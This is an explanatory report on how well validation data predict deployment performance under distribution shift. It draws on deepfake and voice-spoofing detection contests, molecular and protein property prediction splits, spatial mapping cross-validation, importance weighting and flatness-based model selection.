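Researchers who tune a detector usually hold the test data too, and can end up using them to choose a checkpoint. A contest makes this much harder because the organizers score entries on data that no entrant has seen. Entrants tune their detectors on labelled training and development (validation) data that the organizers release. The development data serve as the proxy shift, and the hidden test data represent the deployment shift. Because many teams enter, the results can also show how well the proxy ranks seriously tuned candidates.

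Many contests, though, have a public leaderboard where entrants can score one model after another on a separate test set while the contest is running, so they can use that set as another validation set.

### Why a hidden score falls

Most entries score lower on the hidden test than on the development data, for three possible reasons. The hidden data may be harder, with noisier recordings or blurrier faces. The entrants may have overfitted the development set. Or the development data may be a poor proxy, so changes that improve a detector's score on it don't help on the hidden data.

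The reason matters because harder data doesn't necessarily change which detector is best, and more development data of the same kind would reduce overfitting but not improve a poor proxy. Two comparisons help distinguish the three reasons. If an entry also does worse on new data of the same kind as the development data, it has probably overfitted. If it does well on that new data but loses to a simple baseline on the hidden data, the development data is probably a poor proxy, since the baseline shows that the hidden data can be classified better.

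### Swapped faces in clips of paid actors and clips from the internet

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge ran from December 2019 to March 2020 and attracted 2,114 teams. They had to detect videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, describe the data:

| | Training | Public test | Hidden test |
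|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with fakes | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Source | Paid actors | Other paid actors | Half new actors, half internet |
| Face-swapping methods in the actors' clips | Four | The same four and StyleGAN | The same four |
| Alterations such as blur or overlaid text | None | 79% of clips | 79% of clips, with some new kinds |

Entrants used the public test set through a leaderboard and submitted more than 35,000 models. For the hidden test, they submitted their code and the organizers ran it.

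Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports an accuracy of 82.56% for the best model on the public data and 65.18% for the winner on the hidden data. The winner had ranked fourth on the public data, so the two figures belong to different models. They are probably not accuracies. A second page from Meta AI (2020) calls the 65.18% an average precision. The organizers ranked the entries by log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the right answer. A model that answers 50% every time has a log loss of 0.693. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, so the published figure looks like a converted log loss. If so, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities the winner gave to the right answers, and the best public log loss was about 0.192.

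The ranking changed considerably between the public and hidden tests. The top five entries on the hidden test had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public one, so none of the public top three was among them. But the top scores were very close, with only 0.009 between first and fifth and less than 0.0005 between first and second, so tiny differences could move an entry many places. Across all the submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that entries with good public scores tended to have good hidden scores. The public test was evidently useful for separating serious detectors from useless ones (about 40% of the hidden scores were worse than answering 50% every time), but it was much less reliable for picking the best of the good ones.

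The hidden test had two halves, and the log losses on each make it possible to look for the cause of the fall:

| Entry, in order of hidden rank | Public rank | Hidden clips of actors | Hidden clips from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

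On new clips of actors, all five did about as well as the best public model had done on the public set, so they show little sign of overfitting. Entries that dropped out of the top five may have overfitted more. Almost all of the drop in performance came from the internet clips, on which the winner did barely better than always predicting 50% and NTechLab did slightly worse.

It is less clear whether the internet clips were simply harder or the actors' clips were a poor proxy for them. Across all the submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found a positive correlation between scores on the two halves. The five entries rank almost in reverse on the two halves (rank correlation −0.8), but this isn't strong evidence against the proxy. These are the five best overall scores and they are nearly equal, so an entry that did better on one half almost had to do worse on the other.

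Part of the fall also comes from overconfidence rather than poor ranking. The best AUC on the internet clips was 73.4%, well above chance, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With the winning model's threshold set to catch a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake, compared with 54% when the threshold was set to catch nine tenths.

Even 54% flatters the detector, because half the clips in the test were fake. To allow for the rarity of fakes online, Dolhansky and colleagues count each false alarm α times:

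weighted precision = true alarms / (true alarms + α × false alarms).

With α = 100, the winner's 54% becomes about 1%.

The public test set contained some novelty, but much of it didn't match what was new in the hidden test. It included StyleGAN, one face-swapping method that was missing from training, but the organizers left StyleGAN out of the hidden clips of actors. Those clips had new overlays instead, and their difficulty would have been hard to guess. A flower crown that covers part of the forehead was the hardest for the detectors, while a dog mask over the nose and mouth was one of the easier ones.

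### Fake voices: the 2019 contest

ASVspoof is a series of contests on detecting fake speech, especially speech meant to fool automatic speaker verification, which a bank might use to recognize customers by their voices over the phone. Before the series began in 2015, researchers mostly tested detectors on their own recordings with a few kinds of fake, which made results hard to compare, according to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019). In these contests, an attack is one method of producing fake speech.

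The usual measure is the equal error rate. A detector scores each recording on how genuine it seems and rejects those below a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more genuine speech but lets through fewer fakes. At some threshold, the percentage of genuine recordings rejected equals the percentage of fakes accepted, and that percentage is the equal error rate. If both are 5%, the equal error rate is 5%. Finding this threshold requires the test labels, so the equal error rate measures how well a detector separates real from fake but not whether the detector's own operating threshold works.

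In the 2019 edition, the training and development data used the same six attacks, A01 to A06. The evaluation data, the contest's hidden test, used 13 attacks. *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection* (2020) explains that 11 of these were new, while A16 and A19 used the algorithms of A04 and A06 with different training data. Because the attacks didn't change between training and development, using the development data was close to in-distribution validation.

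Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, compared the five best combined systems on three groups of evaluation attacks. Attacks with entirely new components were about as easy to detect as the familiar ones, and sometimes easier. Results varied most on attacks that shared one component with a training attack and changed another, largely because of a single attack, A17.

A17 converts one person's voice into another's by modifying the original sound wave. The contest's main measure combines the detector's errors with those of the speaker verification system. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means that the detector is no help. A perfect detector would have scored 0.42 on A17. The winning combination scored 0.44, so A17 could be detected, but the next four scored 0.78 to 0.88. Among single detectors, one of the two baselines did better on A17 than any of the top five, although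 all five beat it overall.

One team came closer to shifted validation by holding out two of the six known attacks and using them to decide when to stop training. It finished third among the combined systems, with an equal error rate of 2.64%, but had the highest cost of the top five on A17, the attack that mattered most. One team's result can't show whether the method helps in general, but in this case holding out two attacks was not enough to guard against A17.

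### Simulated and real replays

The 2019 contest also had a separate part on replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of the victim's voice to a microphone. The organizers simulated rooms, distances and loudspeakers on a computer for the training, development and evaluation data. No exact room or loudspeaker setting appeared in more than one of the three. They also added real replays, recorded at three sites, which entrants hadn't been told to prepare for and which did not count towards the ranking. These are the equal error rates, in percent, of the top five single detectors and the two baselines:

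| Detector | Simulated replays | Real replays |
|---|---|---|
| T28 | 0.5 | 19.7 |
| T10 | 1.1 | 37.0 |
| T45 | 1.2 | 25.0 |
| T44 | 1.3 | 41.1 |
| T53 | 1.7 | 32.6 |
| Baseline B01 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Baseline B02 | 13.5 | 29.4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.07, so the simulated scores are almost useless for predicting which of these seven systems would do best on real replays. Choosing T28 for its simulated score would have led to a regret of 7.0 points compared with B01, a simpler system that T28 had easily beaten on the simulated data.

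This is the clearest case of a poor proxy in these contests. The top five did extremely well on fresh simulated data, so they hadn't just overfitted the development recordings. The real recordings weren't much harder for B01, so the top five had apparently learned to rely on properties of the simulation. Nautsch and colleagues think the most likely difference is background noise, which the simulation lacked. A small set of real replays would probably have revealed the problem, whereas more simulated rooms would not have.

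Combining detectors didn't protect entrants against the shift from simulated to real replays. The T28 team's combined system had a slightly lower error rate than its single detector on simulated replays (0.4% versus 0.5%) but a much higher one on real replays (30.7% versus 19.7%).

### Separate attacks for development in ASVspoof 5

For ASVspoof 5, the organizers changed the design to use eight attacks for training (A01–A08), eight others for development (A09–A16) and 16 more for evaluation (A17–A32) (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). No speaker appears in more than one set either. Entrants could therefore tune their detectors on attacks that were not in the training set, much as developers of image detectors can hold out some generators for validation.

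The development attacks are also related to the evaluation attacks in ways that the training attacks aren't. One group of contributors made the training fakes, and a second group made the fakes for both development and evaluation. For both sets, the second group imitated speakers from the same part of the source recordings and adjusted its methods to fool detectors that the organizers had built for the purpose. At least eight of the 16 evaluation attacks reuse something from development. A23, for example, is the development attack A09 with an added filter designed to fool detectors.

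That relationship did not make the attacks easier to detect. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports results for each attack in the part of the contest that combined detection with speaker verification. The entry's overall scores match the winner's. When the team trained only on contest data, its average cost was 0.276 on the eight related attacks and 0.262 on the other eight.

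A28 was by far the hardest attack to detect, with a detection cost of 0.630. It uses YourTTS, a voice-cloning program that also produced the development attack A14. The version used for A28 was pretrained and imitated each speaker without further training. A28 was also the hardest attack when the team used outside data and pretrained networks, with more than twice the detection cost of the next hardest. A developer who had done well on A14 and assumed their detector could handle YourTTS would therefore have been badly mistaken. The same thing happened with A17 in 2019, and Gushchin and colleagues found something similar for image generators that share an autoencoder.

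### Whether the new development set is a better guide

Ideally, we would compare the rank correlation between development and hidden-test scores across editions to see whether it rose. The published results tables for both contests give only evaluation scores, so we can't calculate it from them.

The new development set is at least hard enough to separate one entrant's candidate systems. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) reports development equal error rates of 1.55% to 43.50% for nine combinations of a pretrained speech network and a classifier. The team used these scores to decide what to develop further.

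The choice of measure still affects which candidate looks best. The candidate with the lowest equal error rate, 1.55%, had an accuracy of 87.6%, while another had an accuracy of 91.5% and an equal error rate of 2.17%. Accuracy was especially misleading for a third candidate, which got 77.3% of the recordings right with an equal error rate of 42.70%. According to *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), only about 22% of the development recordings are genuine, so a detector that called everything fake would have had about the same accuracy. The genuine share of the training data is even smaller, about 10%, which can shift a detector's threshold in the wrong direction.

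The evaluation data seem to be harder than the development data. The best equal error rate any team achieved on the evaluation data was 2.59%, using a combination of several detectors, whereas that single unfinished model had reached 1.55% in development. The comparison is only indirect because the systems are different. A harder evaluation set would not be surprising, because only that set includes compression by telephone and internet audio formats and the filters designed to defeat detectors and verification systems.

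Comparing error rates between editions is even less informative. The best combined system had an equal error rate of 0.22% in 2019, and the best in ASVspoof 5 had 8.61% with contest data alone. But between those editions the organizers replaced studio recordings of about 100 speakers with recordings made on many kinds of devices, drawn from a collection of more than 4,000 speakers. They also used newer fakes, tuned to escape detection, and a different main measure. Two detectors that did well on earlier ASVspoof data had equal error rates of 29% and 36% on the new evaluation data. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) warns that the complexity of the new evaluation makes comparisons harder to interpret.

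The test was also not completely hidden, because during the first phase teams could submit up to four entries a day and see their results on a subset of the evaluation data. They could submit only once on the full set, but by then they could have tuned their systems using the subset results. A good final ranking would therefore not prove that the development set was a good basis for choosing a system.

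### A winner with an unusable threshold

In the detection part of ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues ranked entries by a cost that treats the two kinds of error differently:

cost = 1.9 × share of genuine speech rejected + share of fakes accepted.

The organizers calculated the cost at the best possible threshold, which requires the test labels, and again at a threshold fixed in advance. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The first three rows below are the top entries among teams that used only contest data, and the rest are the top entries among teams that could use outside data.

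| Entry | Equal error rate, % | Cost, best threshold | Cost, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| T32 | 8.61 | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| T47 | 9.18 | 0.266 | 0.338 |
| T24 | 10.43 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| T45 | 2.59 | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T36 | 3.41 | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| T27 | 3.42 | 0.094 | 0.138 |

Both winners would have let through essentially every fake at the fixed threshold because of how their scores were scaled, not because the attacks were new. The threshold, −ln 1.9 or about −0.64, is meant for log-likelihood ratios, which can be negative. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems produced scores between 0 and 1, so every recording passed. The rules encouraged properly scaled scores but did not require them, and rescaling would not have changed the main ranking.

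T24's cost at the fixed threshold was almost exactly the lowest it could have achieved with the test labels, even though the attacks were new. The team didn't have those labels, and presumably scaled its scores with the training and development data, perhaps helped by the results on the subset. A developer who had to deploy one of the top three entries as submitted should have chosen T24, which placed third.

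### More recent contests

Organizers have since added further layers of hidden data. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that released its public test images only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed each team one submission. The organizers admit that someone could still have labelled the images by hand and tuned on them, so they ran the leading entries on a second, private test set. They found no major changes in the ranking.

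That outcome is very different from the Deepfake Detection Challenge's. The rules may explain part of the difference, since teams couldn't tune on the public test by submitting repeatedly. But stable rankings across two tests from the same organizers are mainly evidence against cheating. They don't show that the teams' own development data ranked the detectors correctly, or that the order would hold on images from other sources.

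*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a related contest with images from 42 generators and 36 kinds of processing. The contest had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The organizers ranked them by AUC over processed and unprocessed images together. This rewards detectors that work on both, but a single score can hide the kind of reversal that separate scores showed in REALIS.

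Contests on detecting machine-written text face the same problem of unfamiliar generators. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), which covers several language models, subjects and languages, drew 126 teams to its largest subtask. Entries improved on the organizers' baseline in two of the three subtasks, but many struggled to match it in the third. Comparing entries with a baseline on the same texts accounts for the test's difficulty, but only the same teams' development scores could show whether tuning had led them to choose the right detector.

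A 2025 contest on forged identity documents came closer to testing a proxy directly. Teams tuned their detectors on invented identity cards. The organizers then tested the detectors on more invented cards, with both familiar and new forgeries, and on 20,000 real documents from a private collection (Korshunov, 2025). The invented cards counted for 0.3 of the final score. Scoring the invented cards and real documents separately lets the organizers distinguish a detector that fails on new forgeries from one that fails because real documents don't look like the invented ones.

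## Molecules, proteins and maps: matching the split to expected use

Unlike contest entrants, who can't see the hidden data, chemists looking for a new drug often know which molecules they plan to test and lack only the results. Developers can then measure how those molecules differ from the training data and look for a validation set that differs from the training data in a similar way.

### Random, scaffold, cluster and time splits

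Models for drug discovery predict a molecule's properties, such as how strongly it binds to a protein, from its structure. Chemists usually make molecules in series, changing a few atoms at a time, so a dataset contains many near-copies. After a random split, most held-out molecules have a near-copy in the training data, and a model can do well by memorizing it. In *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024), Pat Walters points out that teams often choose a random split anyway, although it tends to make a model look better than it is.

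Chemists compare molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of the small structural pieces each one contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces found in either. If one has 30 pieces, the other has 32 and they share 24, the similarity is 24 / (30 + 32 − 24), or about 0.63. One minus the similarity serves as a distance.

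Three other splits are common. In a scaffold split, developers group molecules by their scaffold, the core that remains without the side chains, and keep each group entirely in training or entirely in validation. In a cluster split, they group molecules by overall similarity. In a time split, they train on older molecules and validate on newer ones, as with the flight delays. Take these six molecules:

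| Molecule | Scaffold | Cluster | Year made |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benzene | 1 | 2018 |
| B | Benzene | 1 | 2021 |
| C | Pyridine | 1 | 2019 |
| D | Pyridine | 1 | 2022 |
| E | Steroid | 2 | 2018 |
| F | Steroid | 2 | 2020 |

A developer who wants two validation molecules could hold out C and D in a scaffold split, E and F in a cluster split, or B and D in a time split. The scaffold split is easier than it looks because benzene and pyridine are rings that differ at only one position, so A and B are still similar to C and D. In the cluster split, the training data contain nothing like a steroid.

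### Whether scaffold splits resemble real use

Scaffold splits of real datasets can also leave test molecules similar to training molecules. *A tougher molecular data split* repeats an example from Walters of two molecules that differ by one atom and have a similarity of 0.66 but different scaffolds. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* measures the effect on 60 datasets of molecules tested on cancer cells. The average similarity between a test molecule and its nearest training molecule was 0.72 after a random split, 0.63 after a scaffold split, and 0.42 and 0.38 after two kinds of cluster split.

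*Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on eight datasets with several kinds of split. The models performed well on scaffold splits and worst on cluster splits. The correlation between a model's in-distribution score and its score on the shifted data was about 0.9 for scaffold splits but only about 0.4 for cluster splits. Developers can therefore probably choose a model by ordinary validation if deployment resembles a scaffold split, but they can't rely on it if deployment resembles a cluster split.

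It is tempting to conclude that the strictest split is the most realistic, and the paper on the 60 datasets does call its own split realistic because it is the most dissimilar. That doesn't follow. *MSAlign* (2026), which concerns identifying molecules from their mass spectra, measures how large a shift each split creates by comparing it with random splits:

shift = distance between training and test data / average distance between two random parts of the same data.

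A value of 1 means the split creates no more shift than chance. According to the paper, a very strong shift may not reflect actual use, because the molecules a laboratory needs to identify will probably be somewhat similar to known ones.

How much deployment molecules differ from the training data depends on the stage of the project. Early on, chemists look for a new starting molecule that they can patent, so they often discard candidates too similar to known active ones. Later, they make small changes to a promising molecule, and nearly every molecule they ask the model about has a close relative in the training data. A cluster split suits the first stage better. It is too strict for the second, where it could lead a developer to reject a model that judges small changes well.

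With time splits, developers don't have to guess how different future molecules will be. In 2013, Sheridan compared splits of pharmaceutical data with prospective prediction, where chemists test molecules after the model has made its predictions. Random splits overestimated the model's performance, splits that held out whole classes of molecules underestimated it, and time splits came closest. But developers outside large companies seldom have suitable dates. Public databases record when a result appeared in a journal, but the results come from unrelated projects, so later molecules aren't improved versions of earlier ones.

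A shifted validation set can also be easier than the shifted test set, even when the same rule produces both. *DrugOOD* (2022) contains datasets for predicting whether a molecule binds to a target. These are the AUCs of plain training, in percent:

| What changes | Ordinary validation | Shifted validation | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assay (the laboratory test) | 89.9 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Scaffold | 94.8 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
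| Molecule size | 92.9 | 81.5 | 67.5 |

In every row, the shifted validation score is closer to the test score than the ordinary validation score is. For new assays it is within two points, but for molecule size it is 14 points too high. The choice of measure also matters. When the assay changed, validation accuracy barely moved (from 89.1% to 88.8%), but the AUC fell by almost 20 points. The table covers only one training method, so these results can't show whether shifted validation would have chosen a better model.

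When candidate models differ greatly in design, the kind of split may not affect which one is chosen. *ChemTorch* compares four models that predict properties of chemical reactions. The models ranked in the same order on random splits and on several kinds of shifted split.

### Matching the distances

If developers have the deployment molecules, they can measure which split is appropriate. Tossou and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Real-World Molecular Out-Of-Distribution*. The procedure is roughly as follows:

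1. Measure the distance from each deployment molecule to its nearest training molecules.
2. Split the labelled data in several ways, such as at random, by scaffold and by cluster.
3. For each split, measure the distance from each validation molecule to its nearest molecules in the remaining training data.
4. Choose the split whose distances are distributed most like the deployment distances.

Suppose four deployment molecules lie 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 from their nearest training molecules. A simple way to compare two sets of distances is to sort both and average the differences between corresponding values.

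| Molecules | Sorted distances | Average difference from deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | – |
| Random split | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Scaffold split | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Cluster split | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.20 |

The developer would choose the scaffold split here. The random split is too easy, and the cluster split is too hard by the same amount. With a different list of molecules to test, the cluster split could be the right choice for the same dataset.

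Tossou and colleagues found that shifts of the size seen in deployment can reduce a model's performance by up to 60% and the calibration of its uncertainty estimates by up to 40%. According to the summary of their results in *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods*, the loss depended more on how developers describe a molecule to the model than on which model they use, and it was smallest with descriptors, which are calculated properties of the whole molecule. Fingerprints, which describe a molecule by the pieces it contains, can't represent a piece that never occurred in training.

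This also makes distance matching depend on how distance is measured. According to the same summary, very new molecules have near-zero fingerprint similarity to everything in the training data, so they all look about equally far away. With descriptors, a few properties that vary a lot can dominate the distance. Two developers with the same molecules could therefore choose different splits.

Matching on distance also ignores how molecules differ from the training data. Validation molecules that are 0.5 away because they are unusually large count as a match for deployment molecules that are 0.5 away because they contain an unfamiliar element. Distance matching makes the shift about the right size, whereas the clustered image splits of Napoli and White make it as large as possible. Neither method ensures that the validation data contain the kind of change the model will face in deployment.

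### The same method for maps

People who make environmental maps face a similar problem. They may have air pollution measurements from a few hundred stations and want a model to estimate pollution in the rest of the country, so they know exactly where it will have to predict. Nearby places tend to have similar values, so the model's predictions get less accurate with distance from a station.

If most stations are in towns, random cross-validation overestimates the map's accuracy, because each held-out station has training stations nearby, while much of the countryside has none. The usual remedy is spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole regions or removes from training every station within a fixed radius of the test station. This can make the test harder than the real task.

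In 2022, Milà and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour distance matching. They test on one station at a time and remove some of its neighbours from training, until the distances from test stations to their nearest training stations are distributed like the distances from the map's locations to their nearest stations. Suppose four stations stand at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 3 of a road, and the map needs values at −3, −1, 4 and 6. Two of these places are 1 km from the nearest station and two are 3 km away. In ordinary leave-one-out testing, every station has a neighbour at 1 km. The researchers would instead remove the stations at 1 and 2 when they test on either end station, which leaves the nearest one 3 km away. They would test on the two middle stations as usual, so half the tests would be at 1 km and half at 3 km, as on the map.

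Milà and colleagues tested distance matching on simulated landscapes, where the true error is known everywhere. Ordinary leave-one-out testing estimated the error well when the stations were randomly spread over the mapped area, or when values were similar only over short distances. Removing all neighbours within a fixed radius gave realistic estimates for new areas but generally overestimated the error within the sampled area. Distance matching was reliable in all the cases they tried.

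Testing one station at a time is slow, so Linnenbrink and colleagues in 2024 developed a version that divides the stations into a few groups. It tries different groupings and keeps the one with the best-matching distances. This is much faster and gives similar estimates. The estimates tended to be more reliable when the distances matched more closely.

Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that spatial cross-validation has no theoretical basis and that nobody should use it to measure a map's accuracy. They recommend measuring new, randomly chosen places in the mapped area, because the average error there is an unbiased estimate for the whole map, however similar neighbouring places are. In their experiment on forest biomass, ordinary cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation did poorly when the sample was strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation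 did worse.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Wadoux and colleagues are right that similarity between neighbours is not in itself a reason to hold out regions. If the stations are a random sample of the mapped area, a random split already creates the right distances, and distance matching removes few or no neighbours. Researchers who can collect a new random sample should do so. Distance matching is for those who have only clustered data, and it assumes that error depends mainly on distance.

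The map experiments tested whether a split gives an accurate estimate of the error, but not whether it leads researchers to a better model.

### Weighting the validation data

Instead of changing the split, developers can keep an ordinary validation set and give more weight to the examples that resemble deployment. This is importance-weighted validation. If p_val(x) and p_dep(x) describe how common input x is in validation and in deployment, the weight and the estimated loss are

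w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_val(x)

estimated loss = (1/n) × Σ w(x_i) × loss on example i.

Suppose small molecules make up 80% of the validation set but only 20% of the molecules in deployment. Small molecules get a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and large ones get 0.8/0.2, or 4. Model A is wrong on 10% of small molecules and 40% of large ones, while model B is wrong on 20% of both. In ordinary validation, the error is 16% for A and 20% for B, so A looks better. The weighted error is 34% for A and 20% for B. These are the true deployment errors, so the developer would correctly choose B.

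The calculation is right only if labels depend on inputs in the same way in validation and deployment. Here, A must still be wrong on 40% of large molecules in deployment. The calculation also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in deployment also occurs in validation, because no weight can make up for missing examples.

Small overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose 10 of 1,000 validation molecules belong to a kind that makes up half of deployment. Each gets a weight of 50, so these ten molecules determine half of the estimate. A common formula for the effective number of examples, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 40 instead of 1,000. This may partly explain why weighting did so badly on the image tasks in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*.

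In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) study neural networks that replace slow engineering simulations, such as one of a metal slab passing between rollers. A simulation always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the assumption about labels holds exactly. But the researchers train on one range of a design parameter and test on another, so the raw inputs don't overlap. They still choose importance weighting for model selection. That can make sense if the weights come from a network's internal features, which their training methods make similar for the two ranges. The guarantee then depends on the features keeping everything that affects the output.

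Adversarial validation is a simpler use of the same information. Developers label every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If its AUC on held-out inputs is near 50%, the classifier can barely distinguish the two kinds, and a random split is probably adequate. If the AUC is high, developers can use the training examples that the classifier most often mistakes for deployment inputs as the validation set. They can also use the classifier to weight examples. If there are equally many inputs of both kinds, an example with a predicted probability g of coming from deployment gets the weight g / (1 − g).

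The method fails when the classifier separates training data from deployment data almost perfectly, with an AUC near 100%. Hardly any training examples then resemble the deployment data, and even the most similar ones may still differ greatly from it. The classifier can also rely on a difference that has nothing to do with the task, such as the number format a new laboratory uses. The developers would then choose validation examples for their number format. They can reduce this risk by checking which features the classifier relies on and removing the irrelevant ones.

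Both methods use more information than distance matching. A developer could also group the validation molecules by distance, measure the error in each group and weight each error by the group's share of deployment molecules. This requires overlap only in distance, which is easier to achieve, but it assumes that molecules at the same distance are equally difficult.

### When the shift changes which model is best

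Nagarsekar and colleagues tested most directly whether validation data helps select good models in chemistry and biology. They trained the same kind of plain neural network with 48 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), width and depth, then applied every selection rule to these 48 networks. They repeated this 20 or 30 times per task with new settings and random seeds, and redrew the data split where the benchmark didn't fix it.

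The molecular tasks were to predict how well a molecule passes through intestinal cells (Caco2) and how readily it dissolves in fat (Lipophilicity). The two protein tasks were to predict how well altered versions of a protein, called variants, function. In GDSC2, the networks predicted how cancer cells respond to drugs that weren't in the training data.

On the molecular tasks, rank transfer was 0.44 to 0.77, even when the test molecules had new scaffolds. It was only 0.19 for unseen drugs, 0.01 on the protein task Amylase and −0.10 on the protein task Hydrophobic Core. For the candidate chosen by validation, the table shows how far its deployment error was below the average candidate's and above the best candidate's. These are median differences in squared error and can be compared only within a task.

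| Task | Gain over an average candidate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Caco2, random split | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Caco2, new scaffolds | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Lipophilicity, random split | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Lipophilicity, new scaffolds, shifted validation | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| Lipophilicity, new scaffolds, ordinary validation | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Amylase | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| Hydrophobic Core | 0.23 | 2.24 |
| GDSC2, new drugs | 0.006 | 0.053 |

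The two Lipophilicity rows with new scaffolds compare model selection using shifted and randomly mixed validation data. In a standard scaffold split, the validation molecules, like the test molecules, have scaffolds that are missing from training. Nagarsekar and colleagues wanted a case where validation should fail, so they kept the test molecules and mixed the training and validation molecules at random. Rank transfer was still 0.72, and the regret was about the same as with shifted validation. The number of replications differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but there is no sign that shifted validation helped. This fits the high correlation that Fooladi and colleagues found for scaffold splits.

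A larger shift also raised the error much more than it weakened rank transfer. Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the Lipophilicity test molecules further from the training data in steps, using ordinary validation each time. The chosen model's error rose from 0.400 to 0.593, while rank transfer fell only from 0.74 to 0.64. On Caco2, the error more than doubled, from 0.354 to 0.834, and rank transfer fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Matching the expected distance in validation may therefore matter a good deal for forecasting a model's error but much less for choosing the model.

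They also tried to make validation fail on the drug task by putting the examples that were hard for all the models in the test set and the easier ones in validation. Rank transfer rose instead, to 0.83 and 0.71 in two replications. Roughly the same examples were hard for every candidate, so all their scores fell together. This split uses the models' errors on the test data, so it doesn't measure real performance, but it shows that a test can become harder without changing which model is best.

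Hydrophobic Core did change which model is best. It contains 24,935 protein variants, and the benchmark splits them by fitness, or how well each variant functions. Variants below the median are used for training and the rest for testing. This split matches the aim of protein engineers, who want variants better than the ones they have. A validation set drawn from the training range favors models that are accurate about poor variants, but deployment requires a model that can predict fitness values higher than any in its training data.

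The network that performed best in deployment was typically four times as wide as the one selected on validation data, with about twice the learning rate and less dropout and weight decay. Searching more thoroughly for a low validation error improved deployment performance on tasks where the rankings transferred, but not on this one.

Matching the inputs would probably not solve this, because the test variants differ in their fitness, which nobody knows before measuring it. But the developers know they want fitter variants, so they could hold out the fittest ones they have and choose the model that best predicts those after training on the rest. For unseen drugs, they could hold out whole drugs for validation; the GDSC2 validation data contained only drugs that were also in training. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested neither approach, so their results show that ordinary validation can fail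 here, but not that shifted validation would fail too.

Their networks were also deliberately simple, without pretraining, and less accurate than the best published models on the molecular tasks. Rank transfer could differ for the large pretrained models that laboratories now use.

### Selecting by the flatness of the loss

The experiment was mainly meant to test a way to choose a model without validation data. A trained network is at a flat minimum if its loss rises slowly when its parameters change slightly, and at a sharp minimum if the loss rises quickly. Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalize better, so perhaps developers could choose the flattest candidate when they don't trust validation.

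Nagarsekar and colleagues measured sharpness directly, by how fast the loss curves upwards in its steepest direction. They also tested a cheaper signal based on the outputs of the hidden units:

P = largest value, over batches of training examples, of (1/L) × Σ ‖A_l‖² / (b × w_l).

Here L is the number of hidden layers, A_l contains the outputs of layer l for a batch of b examples, and w_l is that layer's width. P is roughly the average squared output of a hidden unit, and lower values are supposed to be better.

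The idea comes from a proof about the last layer. For a network with one output and m training examples, the curvature with respect to that layer's weights lies between R/m and R, where R is the largest batch average of the squared length of the last hidden layer's outputs. With 1,000 examples, the upper limit is 1,000 times the lower one, so a network with a higher R can easily have lower curvature, and the limits can't be used to rank networks. P also averages over layers and adjusts for width, which the proof doesn't cover.

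Neither sharpness nor P chose better networks than validation on Hydrophobic Core. Choosing the network with the lowest sharpness gave an error of 25.3, compared with 22.9 for validation and 23.0 for an average candidate. Among networks of one fixed size, sharper ones tended to have lower deployment error (rank correlation −0.76). P alone was no better than validation, and choosing the network with the best combined rank on validation and P was significantly worse, with an error 0.73 higher in the original comparison. The same combination helped a little on the Lipophilicity task with ordinary validation, where the rankings already transferred well.

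On several tasks, P did correlate with the generalization gap, the difference between deployment loss and training loss, but that correlation isn't enough to choose a model. Suppose network A has a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.5, while B has a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3. Even someone who predicted both gaps perfectly would pick the worse model by choosing the smaller gap, because B's deployment loss is 0.8 and A's is 0.7.

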